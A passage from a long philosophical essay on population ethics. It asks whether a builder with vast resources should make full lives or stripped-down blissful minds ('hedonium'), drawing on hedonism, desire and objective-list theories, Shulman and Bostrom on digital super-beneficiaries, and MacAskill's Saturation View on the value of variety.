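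This reply works well against a hedonist who already agrees that the butterfly universe would be bad. It works less well if pleasure couldn't exist without a life under any circumstances. GDP can rise without welfare rising, so we can make sensible judgements about cases where that happens. But if pleasure consisted partly in a lasting subject's attitudes, a momentary butterfly could no more feel pleasure than a triangle could have four sides. People who called the butterfly universe worthless might then simply be noticing that it contained no pleasure.

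But most of the theories of pleasure discussed earlier don't require a life in this way, so this defence probably won't help many hedonists. A hedonist can instead deny that the butterfly universe would be worse than a universe of happy people. The essay calls this view conceivable but "pretty absurd". The GDP analogy no longer supports the argument at this point, so the argument depends entirely on how bad the butterfly universe seems.

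The analogy is also misleading in one respect, because GDP is only a means to other things and is worth nothing when it stops making people better off. Pleasure might be good in itself, even if other things are too. Someone could agree that a universe of butterflies would be much worse than a universe of friends and still think it much better than an empty one.

This comparison is clearer when kept separate from what the builder destroys. The essay *Hedonic Utilitarianism* describes a "mouse-brain utopia", in which engineers discover that the most energy-efficient source of pleasure is a mouse brain in a jar, kept in bliss for about ten years. They turn the Earth into a factory for such brains and eliminate all other life, apart from a few humans who run the factory. The essay says most people would find this horrific. They may well be right, but the killing is a good reason for horror whatever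 the mouse brains are worth. A factory on a planet that had never had any life would be a better test of the brains' value.

### Pleasure that counts only within a life

A utilitarian could say that pleasure is good only when it is part of something like a life. The forum essay accepts that this would avoid the butterfly universe, but points out that the utilitarian would then need to explain why pleasure must be part of a life to be good. Any such explanation might show that something other than pleasure is good.

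The utilitarian can't easily explain it by saying that being alive is good in itself. *The Neutrality of Life* argues that any such view faces a dilemma. If every extra year of life adds some value, a very long life without pleasure, knowledge or any other good thing could be better than a good human life. If the view limits the value of being alive to avoid this, it implies that some very short lives containing nothing but suffering are worth living. The paper concludes that life itself is neutral, and that lives are worth living because of the goods they contain.

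The utilitarian could reply that a life adds no value of its own, but that pleasure has value only as part of one. Kriegel discusses a similar idea about other goods, such as a beautiful sculpture that might be worth nothing to you until you enjoy it. If your enjoyment is worth 10 units by itself and the sculpture is then worth 8, your life improves by 18. Kriegel finds it mysterious that an experience could make something else valuable. It is at least as mysterious that belonging to a life could make pleasure valuable, because a pleasant second could feel exactly the same outside one.

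The utilitarian also has to say what counts as a life. The forum essay warns that if pleasure matters only in beings with beliefs and desires, the pleasures of some animals may not matter. A requirement to have long-term plans would probably exclude newborn babies as well. But if a requirement is loose enough for rats, a builder might easily meet it by making tiny creatures that last a few days, remember where the sugar is and go back for more. These creatures would have lives in the same sense as rats, yet a future full of them would still look much more like hedonium than like a society of happy people.

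Someone might avoid this by counting a pleasure only if it belongs to the creature's normal life. A butterfly's pleasure in nectar would count because feeding is part of how butterflies live. But a builder can also decide what is normal. If the builder designs a kind of creature that exists only for one second of pleasure, that second is its whole normal life, so the pleasure would count.

Pain is a more serious problem for the amendment. Suppose a builder made a mind that exists for one second, in agony, and ran it a billion times. If pleasure and pain both count only within a life, this would not be wrong. Hardly anyone would accept that. But if agony matters outside a life, it is hard to see why pleasure would not.

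A less extreme amendment would say that pleasure outside a life counts for less. This makes little difference if hedonium is efficient enough. If hedonium produces *k* times as much pleasure per unit of resources as a happy life, and each unit of its pleasure has a fraction *w* of the usual value, it is still the better use of resources whenever

*w* > 1/*k*.

If hedonium produces 1,000 times as much pleasure as a life does from the same resources, pleasure within a life would have to be more than 1,000 times as valuable for the life to be the better choice. People who want to rule out hedonium however efficient it is therefore have to say that its pleasure is worth nothing, or that no amount of it can be as valuable as what lives contain.

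### Lives as stories

A life might matter because of how its parts fit together. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), David Velleman compares a life that gets steadily better with one that gets steadily worse. Suppose one person's well-being rises by one point a year from 1 to 10, and another's falls by one point a year from 10 to 1. Both add up to 55, but most people would rather have the life that improves.

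Velleman thinks the order matters because of the story it makes. He compares two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage and are happy afterwards. One divorces and finds someone else, while the other works through the problems and saves the marriage. Even if they are equally happy at every moment, Velleman thinks the second person's life may be better, because the bad years led to the later happiness.

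A hedonist can answer that these stories normally affect how people feel. Someone whose life is improving has hope, and someone whose life is getting worse has regrets. We struggle to imagine the two lives without adding these feelings, even when we are told that the totals are equal. But this reply seems weaker for the two marriages, where many people would see a difference even after accounting for the feelings.

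A single moment of bliss has no story, and the story in a loop never progresses. A builder could give the mind in the loop false memories of a long struggle, as with the man whose girlfriend accepts his proposal. But if a story must have happened to have value, the false memories would add only whatever pleasure they produced.

Hedonium could still have value on Velleman's view. He thinks that a cow can be well or badly off at a given moment, but that its moments don't add up to a life that is good or bad for it, because a cow can't care about its life as a whole. Most people still think it is good for a cow to be comfortable today. Hedonium could be good in the same limited way, and a universe could contain a vast number of such moments even if no subject had a good life.

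Bramble holds that only lifetime well-being is worth promoting for someone's own sake. As a hedonist, he thinks it depends entirely on the person's pleasures and pains, but he denies that it is just their sum. On his view, a purely repeated pleasure, which brings no new kind of pleasant feeling into someone's life, adds nothing to their lifetime well-being. Crisp's oyster therefore soon gets all the benefit it ever will, and Haydn, whose pleasures are much more varied, has the better life.

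Bramble's theory shows that even if only experiences matter, the value of the future need not be the sum of the values of the experiences in it. Some advocates of hedonium argue otherwise, but whether one experience is just like another is itself a fact about experiences, so someone who cares only about experiences can still care about variety.

If Bramble is right, the builder should not keep one mind in the same bliss for a year, since almost all of the year would be wasted. But the builder could avoid this waste without making anything like Haydn, by ending each mind after its first pleasure and making a new one, for whom the same pleasure would be new. A hundred minds that each had one second of bliss would have a hundred good, very short lives, whereas one mind that had the same bliss for a hundred seconds would benefit from only the first second. Unless variety across a population matters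 too, Bramble's theory could favour shorter lives than ordinary hedonism does.

The theory also looks much less plausible when applied to pain. If a purely repeated pain added nothing bad to a life, a second day of unchanging torture would not make the victim's life any worse. Someone could apply the rule only to pleasure, but would then have to explain why repeated pain still makes a life worse if repeated pleasure doesn't make it better.

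### How it would feel

Most people who recoil from hedonium imagine it from the outside, as a grey substance covering planets or as rows of jars. From the outside, the brain of a person on the happiest day of her life would also look like nothing but wet tissue. Carlsmith, who says he is not a hedonist, thinks people are foolish to scorn truly optimal pleasure. If you could experience it, he writes, it would seem like "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love", and like something far beyond that. He considers the image of a lab rat twitching on a heroin drip misleading.

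This is a good reason to distrust the disgust people feel at the jars. But Carlsmith's description could be misleading. Victory and love are normally *about* something, and a mind that could feel them might need an idea of a rival or another person. If the best pleasure really felt like that, the builder might have to keep much of the mental machinery that hedonium is supposed to do without. If it felt like none of these things, we would learn from the description only that the pleasure was very intense.

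Our intuitions may also be unreliable because we learned them from ordinary pleasures. A person who listened to one song all year would get tired of it, and someone who spent the year on heroin would probably ruin her health. By stipulation, neither happens to hedonium, but it is difficult to imagine endless identical pleasure without also imagining boredom. Huemer, quoted in *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, adds that a life containing only one mild pleasure strikes us as meaningless, and that we may think something must be wrong with anyone who has it. These thoughts could make a slightly good life seem bad.

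Huemer also thinks we are bad at multiplying small quantities. If you could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. We may underestimate a universe of tiny pleasures in the same way. This can explain why someone undervalues the oyster or the butterfly, but it is less relevant to people who think no amount of such pleasure would be enough, because they haven't misjudged how large the number is.

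We may also misjudge hedonium because we tend to ask whether we would like to be it. One reader of the defence of the oyster imagines a man who can enter a time loop and live the same good day over and over without noticing. Each day would be better than the average day in the rest of his life. It still seems reasonable for him to refuse, because there are other things he wants to do. The reader concludes that what people have most reason to choose for themselves may not be what is best for them. If so, our reluctance to become hedonium, and lose everything we care about, is weak evidence about whether it would be good for new beings to exist in that state.

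Finally, the blissful mind has no complaints. It isn't lonely, doesn't miss music, and would never disagree with Protarchus when he says that if he has enjoyment he has everything. This shows that hedonium isn't a deprivation anyone suffers from, but it can't show that hedonium is as good as anything else could be, because a mind may be unable to miss something because it lacks the faculties to appreciate it. Someone who has never been able to hear may not miss Haydn's symphonies, but hearing them could still have been good for them.

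These doubts about our intuitions also apply to the case for hedonium. We think pleasure is good mainly because of the pleasures we have had, and nearly all of those came with memories, surroundings and other people. If we can't trust our reaction to pleasure without any of these, we also can't be very confident that such pleasure keeps its full value.

Some hedonists think they have better evidence than intuition. They say we experience the goodness of pleasure directly, as we experience the redness of a tomato, but can't experience the goodness of friendship or knowledge this way. Carlsmith disagrees, arguing that even perfect knowledge of how pleasure feels doesn't settle whether pleasure is good, or the only thing that is. If he is right, after a second inside hedonium you would know exactly what the builder had made, and might well never want to leave, but you would still need an argument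 to show that nothing else was worth making.

### Making room for other things

People who want to fill the universe with hedonium usually accept hedonism and the total view. They think most opposition comes from mistaking the usual signs of a good experience for what makes it good. In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2006) asks philosophers to take hedonism more seriously but does not go as far as these advocates, and his own story about Haydn has helped put many people off hedonism.

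Others would welcome hedonium as long as it did not replace everything else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that people could turn almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium and keep the Milky Way, where human beings and their descendants could flourish for billions of years. Since about a hundred billion galaxies would still go to pleasure, a hedonist would lose about one part in a hundred billion of the possible value, and everyone else would keep nearly everything they wanted for themselves.

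This compromise suits people who want good lives for themselves and those they know, or who think a single flourishing galaxy is about as good as many. It doesn't suit someone who thinks each additional civilisation adds as much friendship and knowledge, and as much value, as the first. They still have to decide whether each galaxy is better used for hedonium or for another civilisation, even if they think both are good.

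## What the cheapest design would be if well-being is more than pleasure

Even if friendship and knowledge are good in themselves, a builder can look for the design that produces them with the fewest resources. The same is true of giving someone what they want. People who value friendship and knowledge for their own sake might expect a galaxy to do the most good as the home of a civilisation, but giving up hedonism is a reason to create lives only if these other goods are hard to produce without them.

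### A mind that wants fourteen stars

If a mind's well-being depends on how far it gets what it wants, a designer can make well-being easier to produce by choosing those wants. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could be given desires that are trivially easy to satisfy. A mind might want at least fourteen stars to exist, or want someone to press a particular red button at least once.

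A desire for the universe to have more than fourteen stars is already satisfied, so satisfying it takes no resources. Satisfying a desire for someone to press a button takes some, but one press is enough for every mind that wants it. If the button takes 1,000 units of resources and a billion minds want someone to press it, that is a millionth of a unit per mind. The builder would therefore spend almost all its resources on making minds that can have such desires.

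Those minds might be even simpler than hedonium, because on this theory they don't have to find out that they got what they wanted, so they don't need to see any stars. They may not need consciousness either. Shulman and Bostrom treat preferences as part of a convenient explanation of how a system pursues its goals, which doesn't cover how the system feels. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also allows that digital minds might have strong desires but lack many conscious experiences. However, a mind that never does anything about stars has no behaviour for a preference about them to explain. The button may be the safer choice, because a machine could at least be ready to press it if nobody else had.

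The builder would want each desire to be strong and to require few resources, but it is hard to say what makes a desire strong. Economists' utility numbers usually represent only an agent's choices. Suppose a machine assigns a utility of 1 to a world where someone presses the button and 0 to a world where nobody does. If a programmer changes the 1 to a million, the machine makes the same choices. In this framework, as Shulman and Bostrom explain, a preference is strong or weak only compared with the same agent's other preferences.

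One solution is to put every agent on the same scale, so that the gap between each agent's best and worst outcomes counts as 1. A machine that gets the one thing it desires then has as much well-being as a person whose whole life goes as well as she could hope. If it uses a millionth of her resources, it is a million times as efficient at producing well-being. Shulman and Bostrom object that this scale might give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind, and that it ignores the emotions by which we normally judge how much someone wants something. But if emotion is what makes a desire strong, the machine needs feelings too, and the most efficient design is hedonium that also has a desire.

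Many desire theorists don't count every desire. Some exclude unreasonable ones, such as a man's obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others count a desire only if the person endorses it or feels something about it. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably meet requirements like these. Endorsement might take only one more desire, to be a mind that wants the button pressed.

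A rule against unreasonable desires is harder to evade, but some reasonable desires take few resources to satisfy. Wanting never to be in agony is reasonable, and a builder can satisfy this desire by making a mind that can't feel pain. To force the builder to make lives, a theorist would have to count only desires for things like love and knowledge. It would then be hard to see why the desires matter more than the love and knowledge themselves.

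A desire to go on existing would be a reason not to make momentary minds, but the builder can leave that desire out. An early death might still be bad for a mind that doesn't object to it. Shulman and Bostrom discuss digital minds that start out mature and could last a long time, but that their owners soon delete to make room for newer ones. If death is bad in itself, frequent replacement makes things worse by causing more deaths per year of life. Suppose a mind gains 1 unit of well-being a second and its death subtracts 100. A mind that lasts 10 seconds totals −90, and one that lasts 10,000 seconds totals 9,900. On this view the builder should make minds last, but each mind could still spend its whole life in one unchanging state.

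### How small a friendship can be

Objective-list theories seem better suited to defending lives, because knowledge, friendship and achievement take time and depend on things outside the mind.

Knowledge is probably the easiest of these to mass-produce. If every known fact counted equally, the builder could fill a galaxy with minds that know only simple arithmetic. Most objective-list theorists would say that understanding something important is worth more, which would take a bigger mind. But the builder could teach one mind physics and then copy it. The copies wouldn't need company, or a simulated world, because their knowledge could be about the real one.

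If well-being includes friendship, the smallest unit a designer could copy is a pair of minds, because a mind with false memories of a friend has no friend. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the basic constituents of friendship might be loyalty, mutual understanding and a history of interaction, which a designer could put together as efficiently as possible.

Larger groups might need fewer resources per friendship. Suppose, as with the castaways, that running one person takes 100 units of resources and each friendship adds 2 units for each of the two friends. A pair uses 204 units for one friendship. Ten people who are all friends use 1,180 units for 45 friendships, or about 26 units each. A hundred use 29,800 units for 4,950 friendships, or about 6 each. Few people could keep up 99 close friendships, but Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could perhaps sustain more and deeper friendships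 than we can. If a tenth friend adds much less to a life than the first, the best group would be smaller.

The shared history also takes resources. Suppose two people have to spend a year together before they are friends. If the builder runs them for two years, half of the resources go on getting acquainted, but if it runs them for a hundred years, only 1% do. This is a reason to run the same friends for a long time. They would also have to remember each other, because two people who forgot each other every second could hardly be friends.

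The builder could skip the first year by copying a pair who are already friends. But it isn't clear that the copies would share a history, because they would accurately remember events that only the originals took part in.

For achievement, Shulman and Bostrom use an account by the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, on which the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans that divide into ever more intricate sub-plans. This rules out the design that would use the fewest resources, a mind so feeble that it struggles to add two numbers. An achiever needs memory and foresight, but not necessarily company or surroundings, since it could work on mathematics. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, allows that an obstacle may be worth overcoming only if there is some chance of failure. That would reduce the builder's output only slightly, since if one mind in ten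 failed, a tenth of the achievements would be lost.

### Whether the goods have to come together

A physicist without friends has a fuller life than a looped second of bliss, but still not a very full one. If the values of the goods on the list simply add up, the builder has no reason to make it fuller. Suppose a unit of resources can produce 5 units of value as knowledge, 3 as pleasure or 2 as friendship. Knowledge is then always the best use of resources, and the best future contains only scholars who have no pleasure or friends. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* raises a similar worry about Shulman and Bostrom's paper, which doesn't discuss whether maximising one good would crowd out the rest or whether a good life needs a balance.

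The goods might multiply instead. With 9 units of resources and three goods, putting 3 units into each gives a value of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Putting in 7, 1 and 1 gives 7, and putting everything into one good gives 0. Forethought's essay suggests a model like this, and notes that a life that is ideal except for chronic pain may be closer in value to an average life than to the best ones. But the essay applies the model mainly to whole futures. If the goods multiply within each life, the builder has to make well-rounded lives. If they multiply only across the future as a whole, a galaxy of scholars and a galaxy of bliss might together be just as good.

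*Lopsided Lives* (Pummer 2017) presents a problem for pluralists, who think there are several basic goods. Many people think there is a limit to how good a life with no pleasure and a great deal of pain could be, however much knowledge and friendship it contained. A hedonist can easily agree. A pluralist might say that knowledge can improve a life without limit only if the pain stays below some threshold. But two lives could fall on either side of that threshold while differing by only a tiny amount of pain. Adding the same enormous amount of knowledge to both could then make one arbitrarily good while the other stayed below the limit. Pummer finds it very hard to believe that so little pain could make so much difference.

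Multiplying the amounts of each good leads to the same problem. A life with a billion units of knowledge and no pleasure scores 0, but adding a thousandth of a unit of pleasure raises its score to a million.

The pluralist could instead limit how much the other goods can add to any one life. In Pummer's example, each life has 100 units of pleasure and no pain. Adding 5 units of other goods raises its well-being by 300, adding 200 units raises it by 999, and adding 20 million raises it by just under 1,000. Pummer thinks it implausible that the increase from 5 to 200 units should matter so much when the increase from 200 to 20 million hardly matters at all.

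A builder who accepted these limits would spread the goods thinly across many lives. Twenty million units of knowledge and friendship add just under 1,000 to a single life, but 99.9 million in total when divided among 100,000 lives, and 1.2 billion among four million. Unless starting and running a life takes a lot of resources, the best future would contain an immense number of beings, each with some pleasure, perhaps one friend, and a little knowledge.

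These lives might also be very short. Pummer asks whether an omnipotent being could fit as much knowledge and friendship as it wanted into one second by speeding everything up. If so, the objective goods require many steps in the right order, but the steps don't have to take years. A less powerful builder would still have to run all the steps, so compressing a friendship into a second might save little energy.

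A pluralist could also say that the real goods are composites, such as enjoying a friend's company or taking pleasure in understanding something. Pummer replies that we can gradually reduce the pleasure until only joyless understanding remains, and then ask what that is worth. He suspects that questions like this may lead back to a theory of well-being as simple as hedonism. He also notes that similar questions about frustrated desires might support a different simple theory.

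The pluralist can answer that joyless understanding is worth nothing, and that pleasure with nothing to enjoy is worth very little. If so, the parts are no longer worth making separately, which gives the builder the best reason so far to make a life. This answer may have its own problems with tiny differences, however.

### Nine routes to an efficient life

Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that always gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that derives well-being from resources with superhuman efficiency. They picture minds that are far happier than ours and understand far more, and they describe nine ways to make them. Most of these would help a fragment of a life at least as much as a whole one.

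Reproductive capacity is an example, because software is so easy to copy that a population of digital minds could grow as much in a few years as a human population does in centuries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that large numbers don't show that the minds use resources efficiently. A builder could copy a looped moment just as fast.

Efficiency depends more on how few resources a mind needs to live. Digital minds wouldn't need physical houses or medicine. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. But a fragment of a mind would need even less, because it wouldn't need virtual houses either.

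A mind that ran fast enough could live through thousands of years in one calendar year. But a faster life, like a faster loop, yields little more per unit of hardware, because doubling the speed takes about twice as much hardware, at least at first. Speed matters more to someone whose life is already under way, since it gives her more time for what she has started.

Hedonic skew means making a mind feel good more of the time. We enjoy food less once we are full, and boredom wears down most other pleasures, but a designer could loosen these limits. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* warns that a mind that never felt sated might get stuck on one pleasure. A hedonist might not object to a life spent repeating that pleasure. But if a good life needs a balance of goods, such a mind could be worse off than we are.

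Hedonic range means making pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce. The same critic suspects that the greatest possible pleasure is equally intense in every conscious mind. If so, the smallest mind that can feel pleasure can feel it as intensely as the largest, which again favours the fragment. A commenter replied that designers could copy a human brain and change it in steps, each making its experiences more intense.

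Inexpensive preferences favour the machine with the button. Preference strength does too, unless strong desires need emotions or a complex psychology.

Objective goods give the clearest reason to make a life. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds that begin with extensive moral knowledge and never do wrong, or that pursue elaborate projects without losing motivation. They also discuss the view that well-being consists in realising one's own nature. Well-being of this kind would be much easier to mass-produce if a creator's intentions could determine a thing's nature, because a machine made to add numbers would then flourish by adding them.

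The remaining route is mind scale, and the best size again depends on how fast well-being grows with the resources used. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the best, unless the concept of well-being is based on human life. Even then, the best mind might not be structured like a human one. For example, much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else.

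### What experts expected in 2025

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, conducted in February and March 2025, about digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. Respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four reported no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

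Survey participants were asked to suppose that someone uses machine learning to create the first digital mind by 2040. They then estimated what share of digital minds' total welfare, ten years after that mind's creation, would belong to individuals with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, the mean 23.1%, and the most common 0%.

Some participants doubted that anyone could build such minds in ten years, or that companies would have a reason to. Others thought more computing power might let a mind make finer distinctions without making it much happier. But some thought utilitarians might create super-beneficiaries deliberately, and that even a few could account for most of the total.

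The answers are forecasts about one decade, so they are little evidence of what a builder with a galaxy's resources could do. The question was also about capacity rather than efficiency, so a mind with 1,000 times our capacity that used 2,000 times our resources would count, although it would be less efficient than a person. Participants had to ignore any mind with much less capacity for welfare than a human, which excludes most stripped-down minds.

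Fifty participants estimated the chance that a computer system could have welfare without any capacity for subjective experience, and their median answer was 10%. If they are right, a builder who left consciousness out of the mind that wants fourteen stars to save resources would probably produce nothing of value.

### Whether efficient minds should replace people

Shiller thinks that once people can make artificial creatures that have much better lives than ours and need fewer resources, humanity should let them take its place. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each human generation could be smaller than the last. His artificial creatures fall in love and write novels, so he isn't arguing for hedonium. But someone who accepted his argument and thought hedonium was better still would have the same reason to replace those creatures with hedonium.

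Most ways of comparing populations seem to favour replacing people with super-beneficiaries. Suppose the resources that support one happy person could support ten of these beings, each with 100 times her well-being. Replacing her would raise both total and average well-being. It would be an improvement even if extra well-being counts for less the better off someone is, because ten beings would take her place and each would be better off than she was. If the swap were repeated, super-beneficiaries would eventually replace everyone.

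A view called group prioritarianism stops this process by applying the discount to groups instead of individuals. In one version, the value of a future is

√(total well-being of super-beneficiaries) + √(total well-being of humans).

With a square-root curve, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of the resources if super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, and about 0.01% if they are 10,000 times as efficient. A logarithmic curve gives each group half, so the division depends heavily on which curve is used, and nobody has a good way to choose one.

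The view also depends on which groups count. One group with 1,000 units of well-being contributes √1,000, or about 31.6, but two groups with 500 units each contribute about 44.7 in total. It would be absurd if dividing people into two groups made the world better, so defenders can refuse to compare populations that contain different groups. But then they can't say whether creating super-beneficiaries would be good or bad.

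Shulman and Bostrom propose giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans, a compromise much like Bostrom's idea of keeping the Milky Way for people. They think this might be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much richer. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against utilitarians in AI companies, compares the human share to a terrarium. It argues that anyone who favours this division would probably choose the AIs over humans if they couldn't have both.

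Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* defends utilitarians by changing Nozick's utility monster example. In this version, the monster is in agony, and resources that would spare a person a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. If nobody owns the resources yet, it seems right to give them all to the monster. So it isn't absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's. Chappell thinks Nozick's original monster seems different either because we can't really imagine anyone so well off, or because we care more about helping those who are badly off.

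This is a good defence of helping a monster that already exists, but it does less to support creating one, because a monster that doesn't exist yet isn't in agony.

Chappell also doubts that a very long life is proportionally better. It would seem irrational to trade fifty more good years for a gamble with equal chances of a hundred more and instant death. One explanation is that much of the value of a life comes from a few core projects, which people can complete in a normal lifespan. If this is right, the builder should give each mind long enough to finish its projects and then use the resources to start someone new. These lives could be much shorter than ours, because the builder could choose projects that take only an afternoon.

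### Two ways to waste a galaxy

A builder who is unsure which theory of well-being is true could make a very large mistake in either direction. Forethought's essay imagines a future filled with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. An objective-list theorist might think this future had lost almost everything of value. Filling the future with friendship and learning would be the opposite mistake if only conscious experience matters.

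The builder could hedge by giving half of the resources to the best design under each theory. This would secure at least about half of the possible value, whichever theory was true. A civilisation of blissful friends would be a better hedge if, under each theory, it did more than half as well as that theory's best design. For example, if it yielded 60% as much pleasure as happiness machines would, and 70% as much of the objective goods as any design could, the builder would be sure of at least 60% of the possible value. But if the friends used 99% of their resources on things that added nothing to their bliss, they might yield only 1% as much pleasure as the machines, and it would be safer to build the friends and the machines separately.

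## Whether endless repetition loses value

If a builder gave half a galaxy to blissful friends and half to happiness machines, the galaxy would still contain only two designs, copied as often as the resources allowed. Some people object to the copying itself. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper by William MacAskill that grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, calls this the monoculture problem. Almost every existing theory of how to rank populations implies that the best use of fixed resources is to keep copying whatever yields the most value from them. MacAskill thinks these theories are wrong and proposes one on which each additional copy adds less value.

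Someone can think that repetition loses value without doubting that the copies feel anything. If Duplication is true, a billion identical brains have a billion experiences, but the last experience might still add less value to the world than the first.

### Two principles that favour copies

MacAskill compares two worlds with equally enormous populations. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, though some lives are slightly better than others, and people differ greatly in their bodies, personalities, interests and achievements. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life.

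MacAskill thinks Variety is better. An earlier forum post, *Population ethics and the value of variety*, appeals to the same intuition by comparing ten equally happy people who are all alike with ten who are all different. It adds that we find it hard to care much more about 100 identical copies of our universe than about one.

But most theories of population ethics accept two principles that together favour Homogeneity:

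- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same individuals, and the first is better for at least one of them and worse for none, the first world is better.
- **Anonymity:** if two worlds have the same number of individuals at each level of well-being, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains three people, with well-being of 8, 9 and 10. By Pareto, raising everyone to 10 without making their lives more alike would be an improvement. Homogeneity also contains three people at 10, so by Anonymity it is exactly as good as the improved world, and therefore better than Variety.

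Anyone who accepts the total view doesn't need the proof, since 30 is more than 27. The proof matters because it also applies to theories that give weight to averages or equality. Homogeneity has a higher average and no inequality.

MacAskill rejects Anonymity because it ignores everything about a life except how good it is. He accepts a narrower principle that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same kinds of lives at the same levels of well-being. He also restricts Pareto to cases where nobody's kind of life changes. The varied world where everyone is at 10 can then be better than Homogeneity. The original Variety may also be better, depending on how much variety is worth.

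### Four arguments for variety

MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight so wonderful that people would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. A builder could produce this moment, but finds another that is very slightly better and takes the same resources. The builder produces only the better moment, over and over, and the original never happens. MacAskill feels that this would be a tremendous loss. He connects this feeling with the principle of plenitude, the old idea that a perfectly good God would create many kinds of worthwhile life, not just the best kind.

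His second argument starts from a single life. If you could live for an extraordinarily long time, you would probably choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if you were guaranteed never to be bored. Some utilitarians, including C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, have suggested judging an outcome by imagining that you will live through everyone's life. If you would want variety across all those lives, you should also want it in the universe.

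Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's forum post *The Saturation View* (2026), doubts that people can really imagine never being bored, because nothing in human experience is like that. Another commenter, on MacAskill's later reply to critics, *The Saturation View: some responses*, would choose the better experience again if all memory of it were gone. This is closer to the position of a stripped-down mind, which experiences each pleasure as if for the first time. The argument from a single life may therefore depend on memory, which hedonium lacks.

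The third argument starts from things that seem to have special value because they exist at all. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than a replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. But these are achievements, and the first explorers did something harder than the visitors who followed them. It is less clear why a pleasure should be worth more because nobody has had it before. One forum commenter imagines a polar bear taking a route no bear has taken before, on a walk that is otherwise like any other for the bear. The commenter sees nothing especially valuable about this walk.

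Finally, MacAskill argues that valuing variety helps with other problems for the total view. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Another is fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than the certainty of something wonderful. An upper limit on value avoids this. If a guaranteed future has half the greatest possible value, a gamble that has less than a 50% chance of success and yields nothing if it fails cannot be better. These are reasons to adopt a particular theory, though, and they would have some force even for someone not drawn to variety.

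### A mind without boredom

Replying to critics of *The Saturation View*, MacAskill quotes an older example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) lists boredom alongside sympathy and consciousness as qualities so important that without any one of them, the future would lose most of its expected value. He doesn't think every intelligent agent would get bored. An AI that wanted only paperclips would look for better ways to make them until further searching stopped being worthwhile, then keep using the best one it had found. Boredom may have evolved because it made us explore, but we now want novelty for its own sake. Aliens who didn't want novelty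 might "collapse themselves into orgasmium".

Some differences are too small to count as novelty. Playing the same level of a video game forever is still repetitive if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time. Some repetition also doesn't matter, since people don't need new ways to breathe. Yudkowsky thinks novelty matters somewhere between these extremes, where there is something new to learn.

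One commenter replied that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Another compared people who can enjoy *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who always need the next *Final Fantasy*, and pointed out that the second group will use far more energy to have fun. If both groups enjoy themselves equally, someone who cares only about total pleasure should create more people like the first group.

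Katja Grace responds differently to Yudkowsky's example in *But exactly how complex and fragile*. She doubts that an AI would make such a drastic mistake. A person who writes down a definition of a good future might forget boredom, but an AI that learned from many examples of human flourishing would probably make smaller errors, just as a system trained on faces is unlikely to leave out nostrils. People might also have time to correct the errors if AI gained influence gradually. The result could be a wonderful utopia, though not the best imaginable.

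Grace isn't defending endless repetition, but under the Saturation View even a small error could lose a great deal of value. MacAskill points out that a future full of joyful and diverse human-like lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if most kinds of valuable experience are unlike any that humans have.

### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill pictures all possible types of experience as points on a landscape, with similar types close together. An experience's type depends on whether it is one of joy, awe or cosiness, what it is about, how complex it is, and perhaps how long it lasts. It doesn't depend on how good the experience is, so two people could have the same type of experience and enjoy it to different degrees.

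Each good experience shines a light on its own point and on nearby points, out to a distance called its reach. More light makes a point brighter, but each addition makes less difference than the last, and the brightness can never exceed a fixed limit. The value of the world is the total brightness of the landscape.

In symbols, suppose experience *i* has type tᵢ and well-being uᵢ. The intensity of the light at a point s is

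I(s) = Σ uᵢ σ(tᵢ, s),

where σ is 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 at the edge of its reach. The value of all the good experiences is then

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I(s)) ds.

C(s) is the most value available at s. The function φ rises from 0 towards 1 and never gets steeper, so copies add less and less. The theory then subtracts a total for bad experiences, calculated the same way.

The first copies may still be worth nearly as much as the original. One function that Forethought's draft suggests is

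φ(x) = x / (1 + xᵏ)^(1/k).

If k is 10, this is almost a straight line at first, and even halfway to the limit it differs from one by only about one part in 10,000.

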